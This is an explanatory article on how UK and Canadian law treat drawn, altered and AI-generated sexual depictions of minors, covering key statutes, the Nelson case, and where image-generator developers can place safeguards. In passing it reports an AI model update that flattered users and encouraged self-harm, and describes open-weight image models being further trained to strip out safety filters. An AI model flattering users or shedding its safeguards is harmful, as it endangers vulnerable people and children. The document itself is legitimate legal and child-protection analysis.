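# How national laws on drawn and AI-generated sexual depictions of minors differ, and what that means for image generators

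## The kinds of image and the questions each law must answer

Police forces and child-protection bodies now prefer the term child sexual abuse material (CSAM) for sexual images of children, though many statutes still use "child pornography". Neither term has a single legal meaning worldwide. The 10th edition of *Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a review of legislation in 196 countries by the International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children (ICMEC), found that 125 countries define the material and 140 criminalize simple possession.

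The United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, the United States and Japan all punish sexual photographs of real children, but their laws differ on pictures in which no real child appears. These include drawings, cartoons, Japanese-style animation (anime) and, in the last few years, images that AI systems generate from written requests. A company that offers one image generator in all five countries has to account for the law in each.

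### Four kinds of image

A photograph of a real child records something that happened to that child, in most cases a crime. An altered image of a real child is a sexual image that somebody makes by editing pictures of an identifiable child or feeding them into a generator. The child may never have met the person who made it. A photorealistic synthetic image passes for a photograph but shows nobody who exists. A drawn depiction, such as a pencil drawing, cartoon, anime image or stylised computer graphic, does not pass for a photograph, and it still counts as drawn if an AI system made it. People often use "AI-generated" to mean "realistic", but several of the laws treat the two separately.

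| Kind of image | Shows a real child? | Passes for a photograph? |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a real child | Yes | Yes |
| Altered image of a real child | Yes | Usually |
| Photorealistic synthetic image | No | Yes |
| Drawn depiction | Usually not | No |

The categories in the table can overlap. An artist can draw a real, recognisable child, and a photographer can pose a young-looking adult as a minor. *Terminology Guidelines for the Protection of Children from Sexual Exploitation* (Greijer and Doek, 2025) discusses such photographs alongside computer-made material. It also points out that developers often train AI systems on pictures of real children, so an image that shows no real person may still be partly derived from those pictures.

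### Where the laws differ

Most other questions depend on whether the offence requires a real child. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, signed in Budapest in 2001, is a useful starting point because 82 countries had accepted it by June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's factsheet *AI-Generated Child Sexual Exploitation and Sexual Abuse Material* (2026). Its Article 9 covers depictions of the abuse of a real child, depictions of a person who appears to be a minor, and "realistic images" that involve no real child. The official commentary, the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report*, counts both altered photographs and wholly computer-made pictures as "realistic images", although only an altered photograph has an identifiable victim.

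Governments can opt out of the part on realistic images. In June 2026 the committees responsible for this treaty and for the Lanzarote Convention, a 2007 treaty on the sexual abuse of children, issued the Council of Europe's *Joint statement on AI-generated or altered child sexual exploitation* (2026). It confirms that both treaties cover fully synthetic AI images and encourages governments to reconsider their opt-outs. Greijer and Doek count only three of the 48 parties to the Lanzarote Convention that have opted out of covering the production and possession of images of non-existent children.

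Each law must also settle how realistic an image has to be to fall within it. The treaty wording leaves the status of drawn depictions unclear at best. In 2019 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child went further, naming drawings among its concerns and encouraging states to legislate on representations of non-existing children. *Legal challenges in tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2025), a comparison of five English-speaking countries by the Edinburgh research institute Childlight, notes that concern about drawings and cartoons is not shared worldwide and that research on their effects is not yet robust.

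For AI images, the realism test often leads to the stricter rule. In spring 2024, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline that assesses reports of CSAM, reviewed AI images from one dark-web forum. The Youth Justice Legal Centre's briefing *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) reports that 90% were realistic enough to count as pseudo-photographs, the UK term for images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. Because the sample comes from a single forum, it is weak evidence of what people make elsewhere.

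A person in a photograph has an actual age, even if nobody knows it. An invented character has only an apparent age (how old the character looks) and perhaps a stated one, in a caption or storyline, and the two can conflict. A law based on apparent age covers a character who looks like a minor even if the author calls her an adult, while a law based on stated age lets the author decide. Under the Council of Europe commentary, a country may acquit a defendant who establishes that the person depicted was not in fact a minor. A defendant could prove this about a young-looking adult actor, but it is much less clear what the equivalent proof would be for an invented character.

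Laws also differ on whether an image's character or merit can make it legal. The cybercrime treaty leaves the meaning of "pornographic" to national standards, and under its commentary, material with artistic, medical or scientific merit may not count as pornographic. A country can require the prosecutor to prove that an image is obscene, or it can allow artistic merit as a defence. In US law, obscenity is sexual material that fails a three-part test and therefore loses the protection of the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech.

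Finally, a law must specify which acts it forbids. Making an image, sharing it and keeping it privately are separate acts, and a country may punish one of them for photographs but not for drawings. The Council of Europe commentary defends punishing possession on the ground that it stimulates demand. This reasoning is easy to follow for photographs, since demand for them is demand for abuse. It is harder to apply when the person who keeps a drawing also drew it and has shown it to nobody. Online generators make the three acts harder to separate, because a company's server makes the file, sends it to the customer and may store a copy, all within seconds of one request.

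### How a generator works, and where its maker can intervene

A text-to-image generator is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts using captioned pictures, often billions of them. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, describe the diffusion model, the dominant type when they wrote. In training, the developer adds random noise, similar to television static, to a picture and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at removing the noise, with the caption as a guide. After enough repetitions, the weights capture which shapes, colours and textures go with which words.

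To produce a picture, the model starts from pure noise. It splits the user's request into short pieces of text called tokens, relates them to visual patterns from its training, and removes a little noise at each step so that the image matches the request more closely. The result is normally a new picture, not a copy of a stored one.

An image model learns style as it learns any other pattern, so the same model can produce a photorealistic image or a cartoon from nearly the same request. The two images may fall under different offences, and in some countries one of them may not be an offence at all.

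A model can also combine things that never appeared together in its training data. In *Position*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on separate sets of photographs, one of people with blonde hair and one of people in eyeglasses. The models could then generate blonde people in eyeglasses, although the training data contained no examples of the combination. The experiment used harmless stand-ins because in the United States it is illegal for a developer to generate CSAM deliberately, even as a test. The concern is that a model that has learned about children and adult pornography separately could combine the two. If so, removing every illegal photograph from the training data, which is already difficult, might not make the model safe.

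The developer can intervene at four points:

- **Training data.** Hash matching, which compares digital fingerprints, finds copies of known illegal files. A classifier, a model that sorts images into categories, can flag files that nobody has catalogued. Some developers also take out adult pornography, to make harmful combinations less likely.
- **The request.** A filter can refuse what the user asks for before the model generates anything.
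- **The output.** A classifier can inspect the finished picture and block it before the user sees it.
- **Release.** The developer can keep the model on its own servers or publish the weights for anyone to download.

*Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), an industry framework from the US child-safety organisation Thorn, arranges the safeguards in a similar order, under the headings develop, deploy and maintain. Thorn lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI among the companies publicly committed to its principles.

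A developer's decision about whether to publish a model's weights affects all its other decisions. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the control a developer gives up by publishing them. Request and output filters are separate programs from the model, so anyone with a private copy can run it without them. The developer can't see the requests or the pictures, and has no account to suspend. Users can also train their copy further, which can undo safety measures or add abilities that the developer tried to keep out.

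The developer also cannot recall a model after publishing its weights. When an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which ran on OpenAI's own servers, flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights and people were downloading the model more than three million times a month. Image models already present this problem. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight diffusion models have become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM.

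According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), developers have partial remedies: they can embed watermarks or fingerprints that help trace a modified model to its source, and they can monitor publicly hosted versions for signs of abuse. Neither method reveals what happens on a private computer. Careful selection of training data is especially important for open models because its effects remain in the downloaded file, though further training can weaken that protection too.

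### The reasons for and against criminalising

The simplest reason for a criminal law is harm to the child shown. A photograph keeps a record of abuse in circulation, and the trade in such photographs gives people a motive to commit more. An altered image can be made without anyone touching the child, but the child is recognisable, and others may believe or share the picture. Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe victims' reports of humiliation, anxiety and loss of control over their own image. Offenders also use such images for blackmail. Of the reports of financial sexual extortion in which the tactics could be identified, 11% involved threats with fabricated sexual imagery of the child.

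None of this applies directly to a photorealistic synthetic image or to a drawing of an invented character. For those, governments cite wider harms, for which the evidence is uneven.

Hindered investigation is the most concrete of them. Police who find a realistic image have to work out whether the child exists and needs rescue, and investigating an invented child takes time away from helping real ones. This argument depends entirely on realism, so it has little force against a cartoon. The argument about grooming may apply to cartoons too, because an offender can show a child sexual images to make abuse seem ordinary, and there is no obvious reason why only realistic ones would have that effect.

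The normalisation argument is that such images make sexual interest in children seem acceptable and lead some viewers on to worse. It would apply to every kind of image, but it is also the hardest argument to establish. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Insoll and others in which CSAM users who viewed such material more often, or viewed more extreme material, were more likely to seek contact with children. This is a correlation, and it concerns CSAM users in general rather than people who look only at drawings or synthetic images. In some population studies, by contrast, wider access to pornography coincided with fewer sexual offences, though such natural experiments are difficult to interpret.

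One objection to criminalisation is that the state would be punishing expression that has no victim. Its best-known statement is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), where the majority objected to a ban on speech that "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". Some writers add that synthetic material might divert people from offending. Ó Ciardha and colleagues reject this for AI-generated CSAM because the material is unlimited in quantity, people use it in private without supervision, and it often depicts real children. They leave a little room for research into carefully controlled alternatives.

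Scholars who doubt the evidence of harm reach different conclusions. The philosopher Neil Levy, in *Virtual child pornography* (2002), found the evidence of harm to actual children "at best, inconclusive", but argued that the material was still harmful because it eroticises inequality and so contributes to the subordination of women. The legal scholar Suzanne Ost, in *Criminalising fabricated images of child pornography* (2010), rejected moral harm as a ground for punishment. She thought the English offence of possessing non-photographic images would have been easier to justify if it had covered only images of real abuse or recognisable children, or if it had targeted creators and distributors.

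In *Criminalising fictional child abuse material*, Al-Alosi draws a related line for Australia, accepting a ban on spreading openly fictional material but not on privately possessing works a person created alone. These positions reflect a dispute over who must prove harm or harmlessness. Ó Ciardha and colleagues say that the claim of harmlessness is extraordinary and demands extraordinary evidence. A liberal of Ost's kind expects the state to show harm before it punishes anyone. For drawn depictions, where the research is thinnest, the outcome may well depend on who bears the burden of proof.

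## United Kingdom: separate offences for realistic and drawn images

The United Kingdom criminalises both realistic and drawn images, but under separate statutes with different tests and maximum sentences. In England and Wales, a picture that looks like an indecent photograph of a child comes under the Protection of Children Act 1978, even if a computer made it. Scotland and Northern Ireland have close equivalents. A cartoon or drawing may come under section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland but not Scotland. In 2026 Parliament added an offence aimed at AI models and another aimed at pornography in which adults pose as children.

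### Images that look like photographs

Section 1 of the 1978 Act makes it an offence to take, make, distribute, show or advertise an indecent photograph of a child, or to possess one with a view to distributing or showing it. A child is anyone under 18. Simple possession is an offence under section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988.

Parliament passed the 1978 Act with film cameras in mind. In 1994 it widened the Act to include pseudo-photographs, which are images that look like photographs. The definition depends on appearance, so it also covers realistic output from AI image generators. Vicky Lankester, a lawyer at the London firm Brett Wilson, told GLI News in July 2026 that it is irrelevant whether the picture shows an actual child, as long as it appears to be a photograph.

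The Crown Prosecution Service's *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, the guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, applies the definition through a practical test. Prosecutors should treat an image as a photograph if it would look like one when printed. The CPS also notes that software can make a genuine photograph look AI-generated. If the law required proof of a real child, offenders would have a reason to disguise photographs this way.

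The picture must also be indecent. Jurors judge this by an objective standard, taking the child's age into account, and the photographer's motive is irrelevant. They also decide for themselves whether the person shown is under 18, because the courts do not admit expert evidence on the question. The prosecution must prove that a drawing is obscene and was produced for sexual arousal, but it does not have to prove either for a realistic picture.

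The courts have given the word "make" a very wide meaning. According to the CPS, a person can make an indecent image by opening an email attachment, downloading a file or causing a picture to appear on a screen during a live stream. On that reading, someone who asks an AI system for such an image and looks at the result has almost certainly made it, even without saving a copy. The cases the CPS cites concern individual users, so they do not settle whether a company whose server produces the picture at a customer's request has made it too.

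Proving a legitimate reason is a defence to distributing or possessing an indecent photograph, but not to making one. This is a problem for a company that wants to test whether its own model can produce illegal images, and the 2026 legislation lets ministers authorise such testing.

### Prohibited images

Section 62 of the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*, in force since April 2010, makes it an offence to possess a "prohibited image" of a child. The CPS says the offence targets computer-generated images, cartoons, manga (Japanese comics) and drawings. To be prohibited, an image must be pornographic, show a kind of content listed in the section, and be "grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character".

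An image is pornographic if one must reasonably assume that somebody produced it solely or principally for sexual arousal. If the defendant has the image as part of a series, the jury also considers the series, so a panel that looks pornographic in isolation might not be pornographic as part of a graphic novel about abuse. The answer could change if a reader cut out the panel and kept it separately, because the section refers to the image as the police find it in the person's possession. Most AI generators produce single pictures, which have no story to affect the judgment.

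The content test is narrower than indecency. The image must focus solely or principally on a child's genital or anal area, or show a listed sexual act that involves a child or takes place in a child's presence. The section does not cover a drawing that is only suggestive, although a photograph of the same scene might be indecent.

Under the third test, the CPS treats "grossly offensive" and "disgusting" as examples of obscenity rather than separate standards, and gives "obscene" its ordinary dictionary meaning. Artistic merit is not a defence in its own right. The official explanatory notes to the 2009 Act list three defences: the person had a legitimate reason for possessing the image, they had not seen it and had no cause to suspect what it was, or someone sent it to them unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

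Section 65 of the Act extends the offence to imaginary children and bases their age on the impression the image conveys. If the predominant impression is of a child, the law treats the character as a child even if some physical characteristics are those of an adult. This test creates uncertainty for anime, whose artists often give adult characters youthful faces. Two juries could reasonably disagree about such a character, and a company that wants to automate the judgment has no official age or document to check it against.

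The section 62 offence excludes films and other video works that the British Board of Film Classification has certified, so owning a certified animated film is not an offence under that section even if one of its scenes would otherwise qualify. The exclusion no longer applies if a person extracts a scene, or a single frame, for sexual arousal. Because it depends on a certificate for a video work, it does not cover printed comics or newly generated images.

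The two sets of offences do not overlap, because section 65 excludes indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs from the definition of a prohibited image. The CPS warns prosecutors not to charge section 62 by mistake when the picture looks like a photograph. The choice of charge has large consequences for the defendant. The table shows the maximum sentences, as listed in the government document *Fact sheet Paedophile manuals Act*, and the other main differences.

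| | Photographs and pseudo-photographs | Prohibited images |
|---|---|---|
| Main law in England and Wales | Protection of Children Act 1978; Criminal Justice Act 1988, section 160 | Coroners and Justice Act 2009, section 62 |
| Content | Indecent | Pornographic, on the statutory list and obscene in character |
| Acts | Making, distributing, showing, advertising and possessing | Possessing |
| Maximum sentence | Ten years, or five for simple possession | Three years |
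| Sex offenders' register | Automatic on conviction | Only for adults sentenced to two years or more |

Daniel Jackson, a criminal lawyer at BCL Solicitors, told GLI News that dividing images this way can be difficult. AI pictures now range gradually from plainly artificial to fully photorealistic, and it may be unclear which offence applies to one that is highly realistic but still recognisably synthetic. The print test gives prosecutors a way to decide, but two people applying it to the same polished computer rendering could disagree. The maximum sentence for possession is five years under one offence and three under the other.

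### The case against section 62

Section 62 applies only to possession. Publishing an obscene drawing was already an offence under the Obscene Publications Act 1959, so the main change in 2009 was to make private owners criminally liable too. In 2010, Suzanne Ost found this extension, among other features of the law, hard to justify.

Supporters could argue that the law created no new category of forbidden picture. In June 2009 the Ministry of Justice asked the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline, to accept public reports of non-photographic images, and the IWF agreed to start when section 62 came into force. In its announcement, which the anti-censorship website Melon Farmers reproduced in *Cartoon Censors*, the IWF explained that the legislation should catch only material that was already illegal to publish. This offers some reassurance to people who buy comics from a legitimate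 shop, but much less to people who draw for themselves, because drawings in a private sketchbook have no audience and so are not published.

The Act also requires the Director of Public Prosecutions, the head of the CPS, to consent before a case can begin. This is a modest safeguard in practice, because any Crown Prosecutor can consent on the Director's behalf, and under a 2016 Court of Appeal decision that the CPS cites, the ordinary decision to charge a suspect can itself count as consent.

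### The Nelson case

A cartoon-like picture can legally count as a photograph if someone made it from a photograph. Greater Manchester Police relied on this rule in the case of Hugh Nelson, a Bolton man who took commissions for sexual images of real children. Rackham (2025) gives the force's account of the investigation in *Evolution of AI in child sexual abuse material*, an article for the College of Policing.

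Most of Nelson's customers were fathers, uncles, family friends or neighbours of the children. They sent him ordinary photographs, such as holiday or school pictures, which he turned into sexual images using 3D modelling software with an AI face-transformation function. He sold the results or published them in chat rooms. The National Crime Agency came across him during an investigation into AI and child exploitation, and Manchester police identified him by tracing his customers' payments.

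Because the images looked like cartoons, they would have failed the CPS's print test, and the police would ordinarily have classed them as prohibited images. Investigators felt that charging Nelson with those offences alone would be a disservice to the victims, since each commission started from a picture of a real child. They found an alternative in section 7(4A) of the 1978 Act, which defines "photograph" to include a tracing or other image derived from all or part of a photograph, however it was made and whether or not it looks realistic.

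The police and the CPS then agreed how to sort the files. Investigators would treat an image as an indecent photograph if they could follow each step from the original photograph to the finished image. They would also do so if chat messages or other digital evidence showed that it came from a photograph, even one they could not find. They would sort the remaining files by appearance, treating those that looked like photographs as indecent photographs and cartoon-style images as prohibited images.

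Investigators therefore spent much of their effort establishing where each picture came from. The software's developers showed them which signs in the code indicated that someone had used the face-transfer function, and the most important evidence came from Nelson's chats with customers. The police identified 1,807 images he had made that qualified as indecent photographs, and 119 that he had distributed across eight chats. Another 1,391 images on his devices remained in the prohibited category because they had no traceable source photograph, so similar-looking images could fall under different offences depending on what evidence of their origin had survived.

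Nelson pleaded guilty to producing, distributing and possessing indecent images, among other offences, and in October 2024 he received a sentence of more than 20 years. That sentence covers several offences relating to the abuse of children, so it does not show what a court would impose for the images alone. Rackham calls the outcome a landmark that is now case law. But because Nelson pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide whether his images derived from photographs, so the wording of section 7(4A) is a firmer authority than his conviction.

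Under this provision, if a user uploads a photograph of a child to an image generator and it returns a sexual cartoon, the cartoon can fall under the more serious offences because it is derived from a photograph. A filter that checked only for photorealism would miss the cartoon.

It is less certain what "derives from" covers when nobody uploads anything. Training data usually includes photographs of children, so one could argue that every output derives partly from a photograph. The criteria in the Nelson case weigh against this reading because they concerned the link between a finished image and a particular source. If training alone were enough, almost every AI-generated cartoon would count as a photograph, and section 62 would rarely apply to AI images. The broad reading is therefore unlikely, although the Nelson case did not test it. A model that an offender has trained further on pictures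 of one child would be a harder case because its output is much more closely connected to the source.

Rackham describes investigations involving AI as still the exception among child abuse image cases, so the courts have had few chances to consider these questions.

### The offence of making or supplying an image generator

Until 2026, British law punished people for making AI images of child abuse but not for owning a model specially adapted to produce them. Offenders adapt widely available models by training them further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the results. The government's *Child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026) cites an anonymous web page, found by the IWF, that linked to models featuring the likenesses of 128 named victims. When the Home Office announced its plans in February 2025, it said the United Kingdom would be the first country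 to create such offences.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. Section 72 makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt something for use in producing "CSA images" (child sexual abuse images) or in helping others to produce them, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

The Act's term "CSA image-generator" covers more than complete AI models, because it applies to any "thing", which includes "a program, information in electronic form and a service". A file of model weights is information in electronic form, and so is a small add-on that changes what an existing model can draw. A website that produces images for customers without giving them the model is a service. Because the section also extends to things that facilitate the creation of images, it could arguably cover a collection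 of pictures assembled to train such a model.

A person who possesses a generator has a defence if they prove that someone sent it to them without being asked and that they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A person who possesses, supplies or offers one has a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect. Other defences cover work on preventing or investigating crime, the intelligence agencies, and the communications regulator Ofcom and those who assist it.

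Internet companies have separate protection when they only carry or temporarily store what users send. A site that hosts models uploaded by its users commits no offence if it did not know that a file was a CSA image-generator and removed it promptly on finding out. This hosting protection fits a library of other people's models reasonably well, but not a company that offers its own model, because the company itself provides the model. Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports* describes a separate duty on some platforms to report abuse material to the agency.

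#### Whether ordinary developers are at risk

In its factsheet, the government says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models specifically to make them better at creating CSAM. However, the Act contains no exemption for developers, so only the definition of the offence can protect them.

That protection is probably adequate for the maker of a general-purpose image model. The section refers to things made or adapted *for use* for creating illegal images, and a developer has not necessarily made a model for that use just because people can misuse it. Parliament could have written "capable of" if it had wanted to cover every model that can produce such images.

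A cautious developer still has reasons to want more than a sentence in a factsheet. Section 72 does not require that illegal images be the tool's sole or main use. Nor does it mention intention, whereas section 77 of the same Act, on running internet services that facilitate child abuse, applies only to a person who acts "with the intention of facilitating" it. Under section 72, a defendant who claims ignorance has to prove it, and this defence covers possession and supply but not making or adapting. The factsheet's summary of the offence leaves out the word "make", the verb that most obviously describes what a developer does. Unlike the section 62 offence, the new one does not require the Director of Public Prosecutions to consent to a prosecution.

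The difficult cases are likely to involve people who modify models for others. Suppose someone adapts an open model to draw sexual anime, publishes the file and learns that many users are producing prohibited images with it. They could say they made it for lawful adult material. A prosecutor might reply that they kept supplying it when they had cause to suspect another use. A court would then have to decide whether the purpose that counts is that of the person who adapted the model or the people who downloaded it.

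The offence applies to companies as well as individuals, as the law firm Osborne Clarke noted in *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026). If a company commits it with the consent or connivance of a director or manager, that person is guilty too. The offence also covers what British companies do abroad, because the Act treats a company incorporated in any part of the United Kingdom like a British national for this purpose. A company therefore can't avoid the law by moving the work to an overseas office.

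No equivalent extension covers foreign companies. Prosecutors would have to rely on the general rule for jurisdiction that the CPS gives, which requires conduct with a substantial connection to England and Wales. Offering an illegal generator to customers in London might well meet that test, but building one overseas without offering it to anyone in Britain probably would not.

#### The difference in Scotland

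In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a "CSA image" can be an indecent photograph, a pseudo-photograph or a prohibited image. The Scottish version of the offence, in section 74 of the Act, covers only indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs. Possessing a model adapted solely to produce drawn images of invented children could therefore be an offence elsewhere in the UK but not, under section 74, in Scotland. The factsheet gives the wider definition for the whole UK.

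The Scottish version fits the government's stated reasons better. The factsheet's argument for the offence is mainly about photorealistic images, often of real children, and it includes no evidence specific to drawings.

Section 75 extends the offence of possessing a "paedophile manual", a guide to abusing children, to cover instructions for creating CSA images. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, these again include prohibited images.

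Section 72 was still not in force on 25 August 2026. Under section 255, most of the Act starts on dates that the Secretary of State sets by regulation.

### Adults who pose as children

Section 107 concerns pornography in which an adult performer plays a child. It has applied in England and Wales since 6 November 2026. The Ministry of Justice's guidance on the new pornography offences, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), lists maximum sentences of three years for possessing such an image and five for publishing it. Sending an image privately to one other person can count as publication.

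The offence applies only if a reasonable person, taking into account any sound or information that accompanies the image, would think that it explicitly and realistically shows sexual activity between real people, at least one of whom is, or is pretending to be, under 16. A pretence does not count if it is fanciful that the performer could really be that young. Performers have a defence for images of themselves if nobody involved was under 16, nobody suffered non-consensual harm, and they share the images only with one another.

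The participants need only appear to be real, and the law firm PCB Byrne concludes in *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026) that AI-generated images are covered if a reasonable person would take the people in them to be real. The 1978 Act already applies to photorealistic synthetic images that appear to show a child. Section 107 adds images in which a person looks like a young adult but a caption, soundtrack or staging presents them as a 15-year-old.

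A drawing cannot meet this test, because no reasonable viewer would mistake a cartoon character for a real person. Drawn images therefore remain under section 62, where the age limit is 18 instead of 16 and a character's age depends on the impression the image conveys. A caption stating a character's age can help bring a photorealistic picture within section 107, but it may make no difference for a drawn character who plainly looks adult.

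## Canada: one broad definition with an exception for private creations

Section 163.1 of Canada's Criminal Code applies one definition and the same range of sentences to photographs, realistic AI images and cartoons, with no separate offence for drawings. In 2001 the Supreme Court of Canada accepted this broad definition but added an exception for material that a person creates alone and keeps for personal use. No Canadian ruling from 2024 to 2026 appears to have decided whether an AI-generated picture can qualify for this exception.

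### What section 163.1 covers

In *An Act to amend the Criminal Code* (2024), Parliament replaced the Code's term "child pornography" with "child sexual abuse and exploitation material". The change took effect on 10 October 2025, and earlier judgments use the old term.

The definition in Canada's current *Criminal Code* covers any "photographic, film, video or other visual representation", however it was made. A picture qualifies if it shows someone who is, or is depicted as, under 18 and engaged in explicit sexual activity. It also qualifies if its dominant characteristic is the depiction, for a sexual purpose, of a minor's sexual organ, or if it advocates illegal sexual activity with a minor.

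The definition also covers audio recordings and writing, including writing whose dominant characteristic is describing, for a sexual purpose, illegal sexual activity with a minor. A detailed request typed into an image generator could arguably meet that test, even if the generator blocked it.

| Act | Maximum sentence | Minimum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Making, printing or publishing | 14 years | One year |
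| Distributing, making available, selling, advertising, importing or exporting | 14 years | One year |
| Possessing | Ten years | One year |
| Accessing | Ten years | One year |
| Threatening to publish or distribute | Ten years | One year |

Prosecutors can use a simpler procedure for possession, access and threats, with sentences from six months to two years less a day. "Accessing" means knowingly causing the material to be viewed by, or sent to, oneself, so a user who asks for an image and looks at it may commit an offence without saving a copy. The maximum sentence for possessing a cartoon is ten years in Canada, compared with three years under section 62 in England and Wales.

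The offence of threatening to distribute the material comes from the *Protecting Victims Act* (2026), which Parliament passed as Bill C-16 in June 2026. The Act also appears to have changed the definition slightly. The Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2025) referred to "a sexual organ or the anal region", and the current version mentions only a sexual organ. The official summary, Department of Justice Canada's *Protecting Victims Act* (2026), does not list this change among the main reforms, and it would be risky to assume that Parliament meant to legalise anything. The Act did not change how the law treats drawn and synthetic images.

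### Why imaginary children count

The wording leaves unclear whether "a person" must be real. That question reached the Supreme Court in the case of John Robin Sharpe, who was charged with possessing child pornography, including possession for distribution or sale. Before his trial, he argued that the ban on simple possession violated his freedom of expression under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The trial judge agreed, as did two of the three judges in the British Columbia Court of Appeal, one of whom wrote that a ban on merely possessing expressive material "bears the hallmark of tyranny".

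In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), all nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the offence and sent the charges back for trial, though three disagreed with the majority about the exceptions. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin's majority first determined what the law covered, so that it could then judge whether the law covered too much. The majority read "visual representation" to include drawings, paintings, computer graphics and sculpture.

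The majority then held that "person", in the part of the definition dealing with pictures, includes imaginary human beings. It relied on Parliament's purpose of criminalising possession of material that poses a "reasoned risk of harm" to children. Evidence suggested that explicit material could be harmful whether or not it showed a real child. The majority also observed that technology could already make it very hard to tell a real person from a computer creation. This reason has become stronger for photorealistic images since 2001, but it never applied to cartoons, so their inclusion depends on the evidence of harm.

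The test for apparent age is whether a reasonable observer would perceive the person in the picture as under 18. The artist's intent and the owner's belief do not decide the matter, so an artist who draws a childlike character cannot make the picture lawful just by intending her to be an adult. A caption is harder to assess because the observer sees it too. The court accepted that a sexual caption can change the meaning of an otherwise innocent photograph, but it did not say how much weight to give a stated age that contradicts the drawing.

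Someone accused of making an image cannot rely on a belief that the person shown was an adult unless they took all reasonable steps to check that person's age and to ensure that an adult was not depicted as a minor. With an invented character, the maker would in practice have to consider how old the character looks.

The definition covers many media but a fairly narrow range of content. The majority interpreted "explicit sexual activity" as acts at the extreme end of the range, involving nudity or intimate sexual activity and shown graphically and unambiguously, which excludes kissing and hugging. A suggestive drawing without explicit content would usually be lawful, as it would under section 62 in England and Wales.

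### How much evidence of harm the Court required

The Charter lets Parliament limit a right if the government can show that the law has a pressing aim, that its method is rationally connected to that aim, that it restricts the right no more than reasonably necessary, and that its benefits outweigh the harm to the right.

The trial judge had looked for scientific proof that possession leads to harm and found little. The majority thought this standard too high and required only a "reasoned apprehension of harm". It said that human behaviour may not be open to precise scientific proof, and that courts cannot demand stronger proof than a subject allows.

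It then considered five ways in which a ban on possession might protect children:

- **Attitudes.** Exposure may make abuse seem normal. The majority conceded that the scientific evidence for this was "not strong" but accepted the connection.
- **Fantasies.** Some studies suggested that the material incites certain people to offend, while others suggested that it can act as a substitute. The majority held that disagreement among researchers was not fatal to the law.
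- **Policing.** Possession charges had led police to producers and distributors. The majority treated this as a useful side effect and did not decide whether it could justify the law by itself.
- **Grooming.** Offenders use the material to seduce children. The majority called the evidence for this "clear and uncontradicted".
- **Production.** The majority found the evidence of abuse in making the material just as conclusive, and thought a ban on possession might shrink the market.

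The production argument, one of the two with the firmest evidence, does not apply to a drawing of an invented child. The grooming argument can apply, but the Court's evidence for it was about sexually explicit material in general. For most drawings, the case for a ban therefore rests largely on the arguments about attitudes and fantasies, where the majority found the science weak or divided. The ban on possessing purely fictional images would have been much harder to defend if the Court had kept the trial judge's standard of proof.

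### The exception for private creations

The law failed in part at the last stage, when the majority weighed its benefits against its harms. Read literally, it made it a crime for a teenager to write a sexual diary or draw a sexual picture that nobody else would see. The majority thought that punishing this came "perilously close to criminalizing the mere articulation of thought" and would add little protection for children.

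The Supreme Court of Canada read two exceptions into the possession offence instead of striking it down, which would have left Canada with no ban on possession until Parliament passed another. The personal-use exception protects writing and pictures "created by the accused alone, and held by the accused alone", as long as that person keeps them purely for private use. The other exception protects private recordings of lawful sexual activity made by or showing the person who keeps them. In *R. v. Barabash* (2015), the Court explained that this exception also requires, among other things, the consent of the people recorded. It is of little use for an AI image of an invented person, because such an image records no activity.

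A defendant who relies on the personal-use exception must point to facts that support it, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The exception covers making as well as possessing, because otherwise an artist could go to prison for making a drawing that was legal to keep. It does not cover publishing or distribution, and it stops protecting possession once the owner intends anything beyond personal use. The United States also protects some private possession, but on different constitutional grounds.

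Justices L'Heureux-Dubé, Gonthier and Bastarache would have upheld the law without any exceptions. In their view, images that degrade children violate children's dignity and equality simply by existing. They thought courts should look at an image's message rather than who made it or how, and they regarded harm to social attitudes as real even though nobody could measure it. This resembles Neil Levy's argument about inequality. On their approach, a private drawing and a private AI image with the same content would both be illegal.

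### The defence for art

At the time of the *Sharpe* case, the Code protected any work with "artistic merit". The majority interpreted this very broadly, to cover any work that could reasonably be viewed as art, however crude, because it thought it irrational to convict bad artists but not good ones. It also refused to limit the defence to harmless works, reasoning that Parliament must have expected the defence to protect some material that carried a risk of harm.

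Parliament reversed much of this in 2005. To qualify for the present defence, the accused's act must have a legitimate purpose related to art, science, medicine, education or the administration of justice, and it must not pose an "undue risk of harm" to people under 18. A genuine work of art can therefore still be illegal. The 2005 changes faced a Charter challenge before the Quebec Superior Court (2020), so their constitutionality is less settled than the Code's wording suggests.

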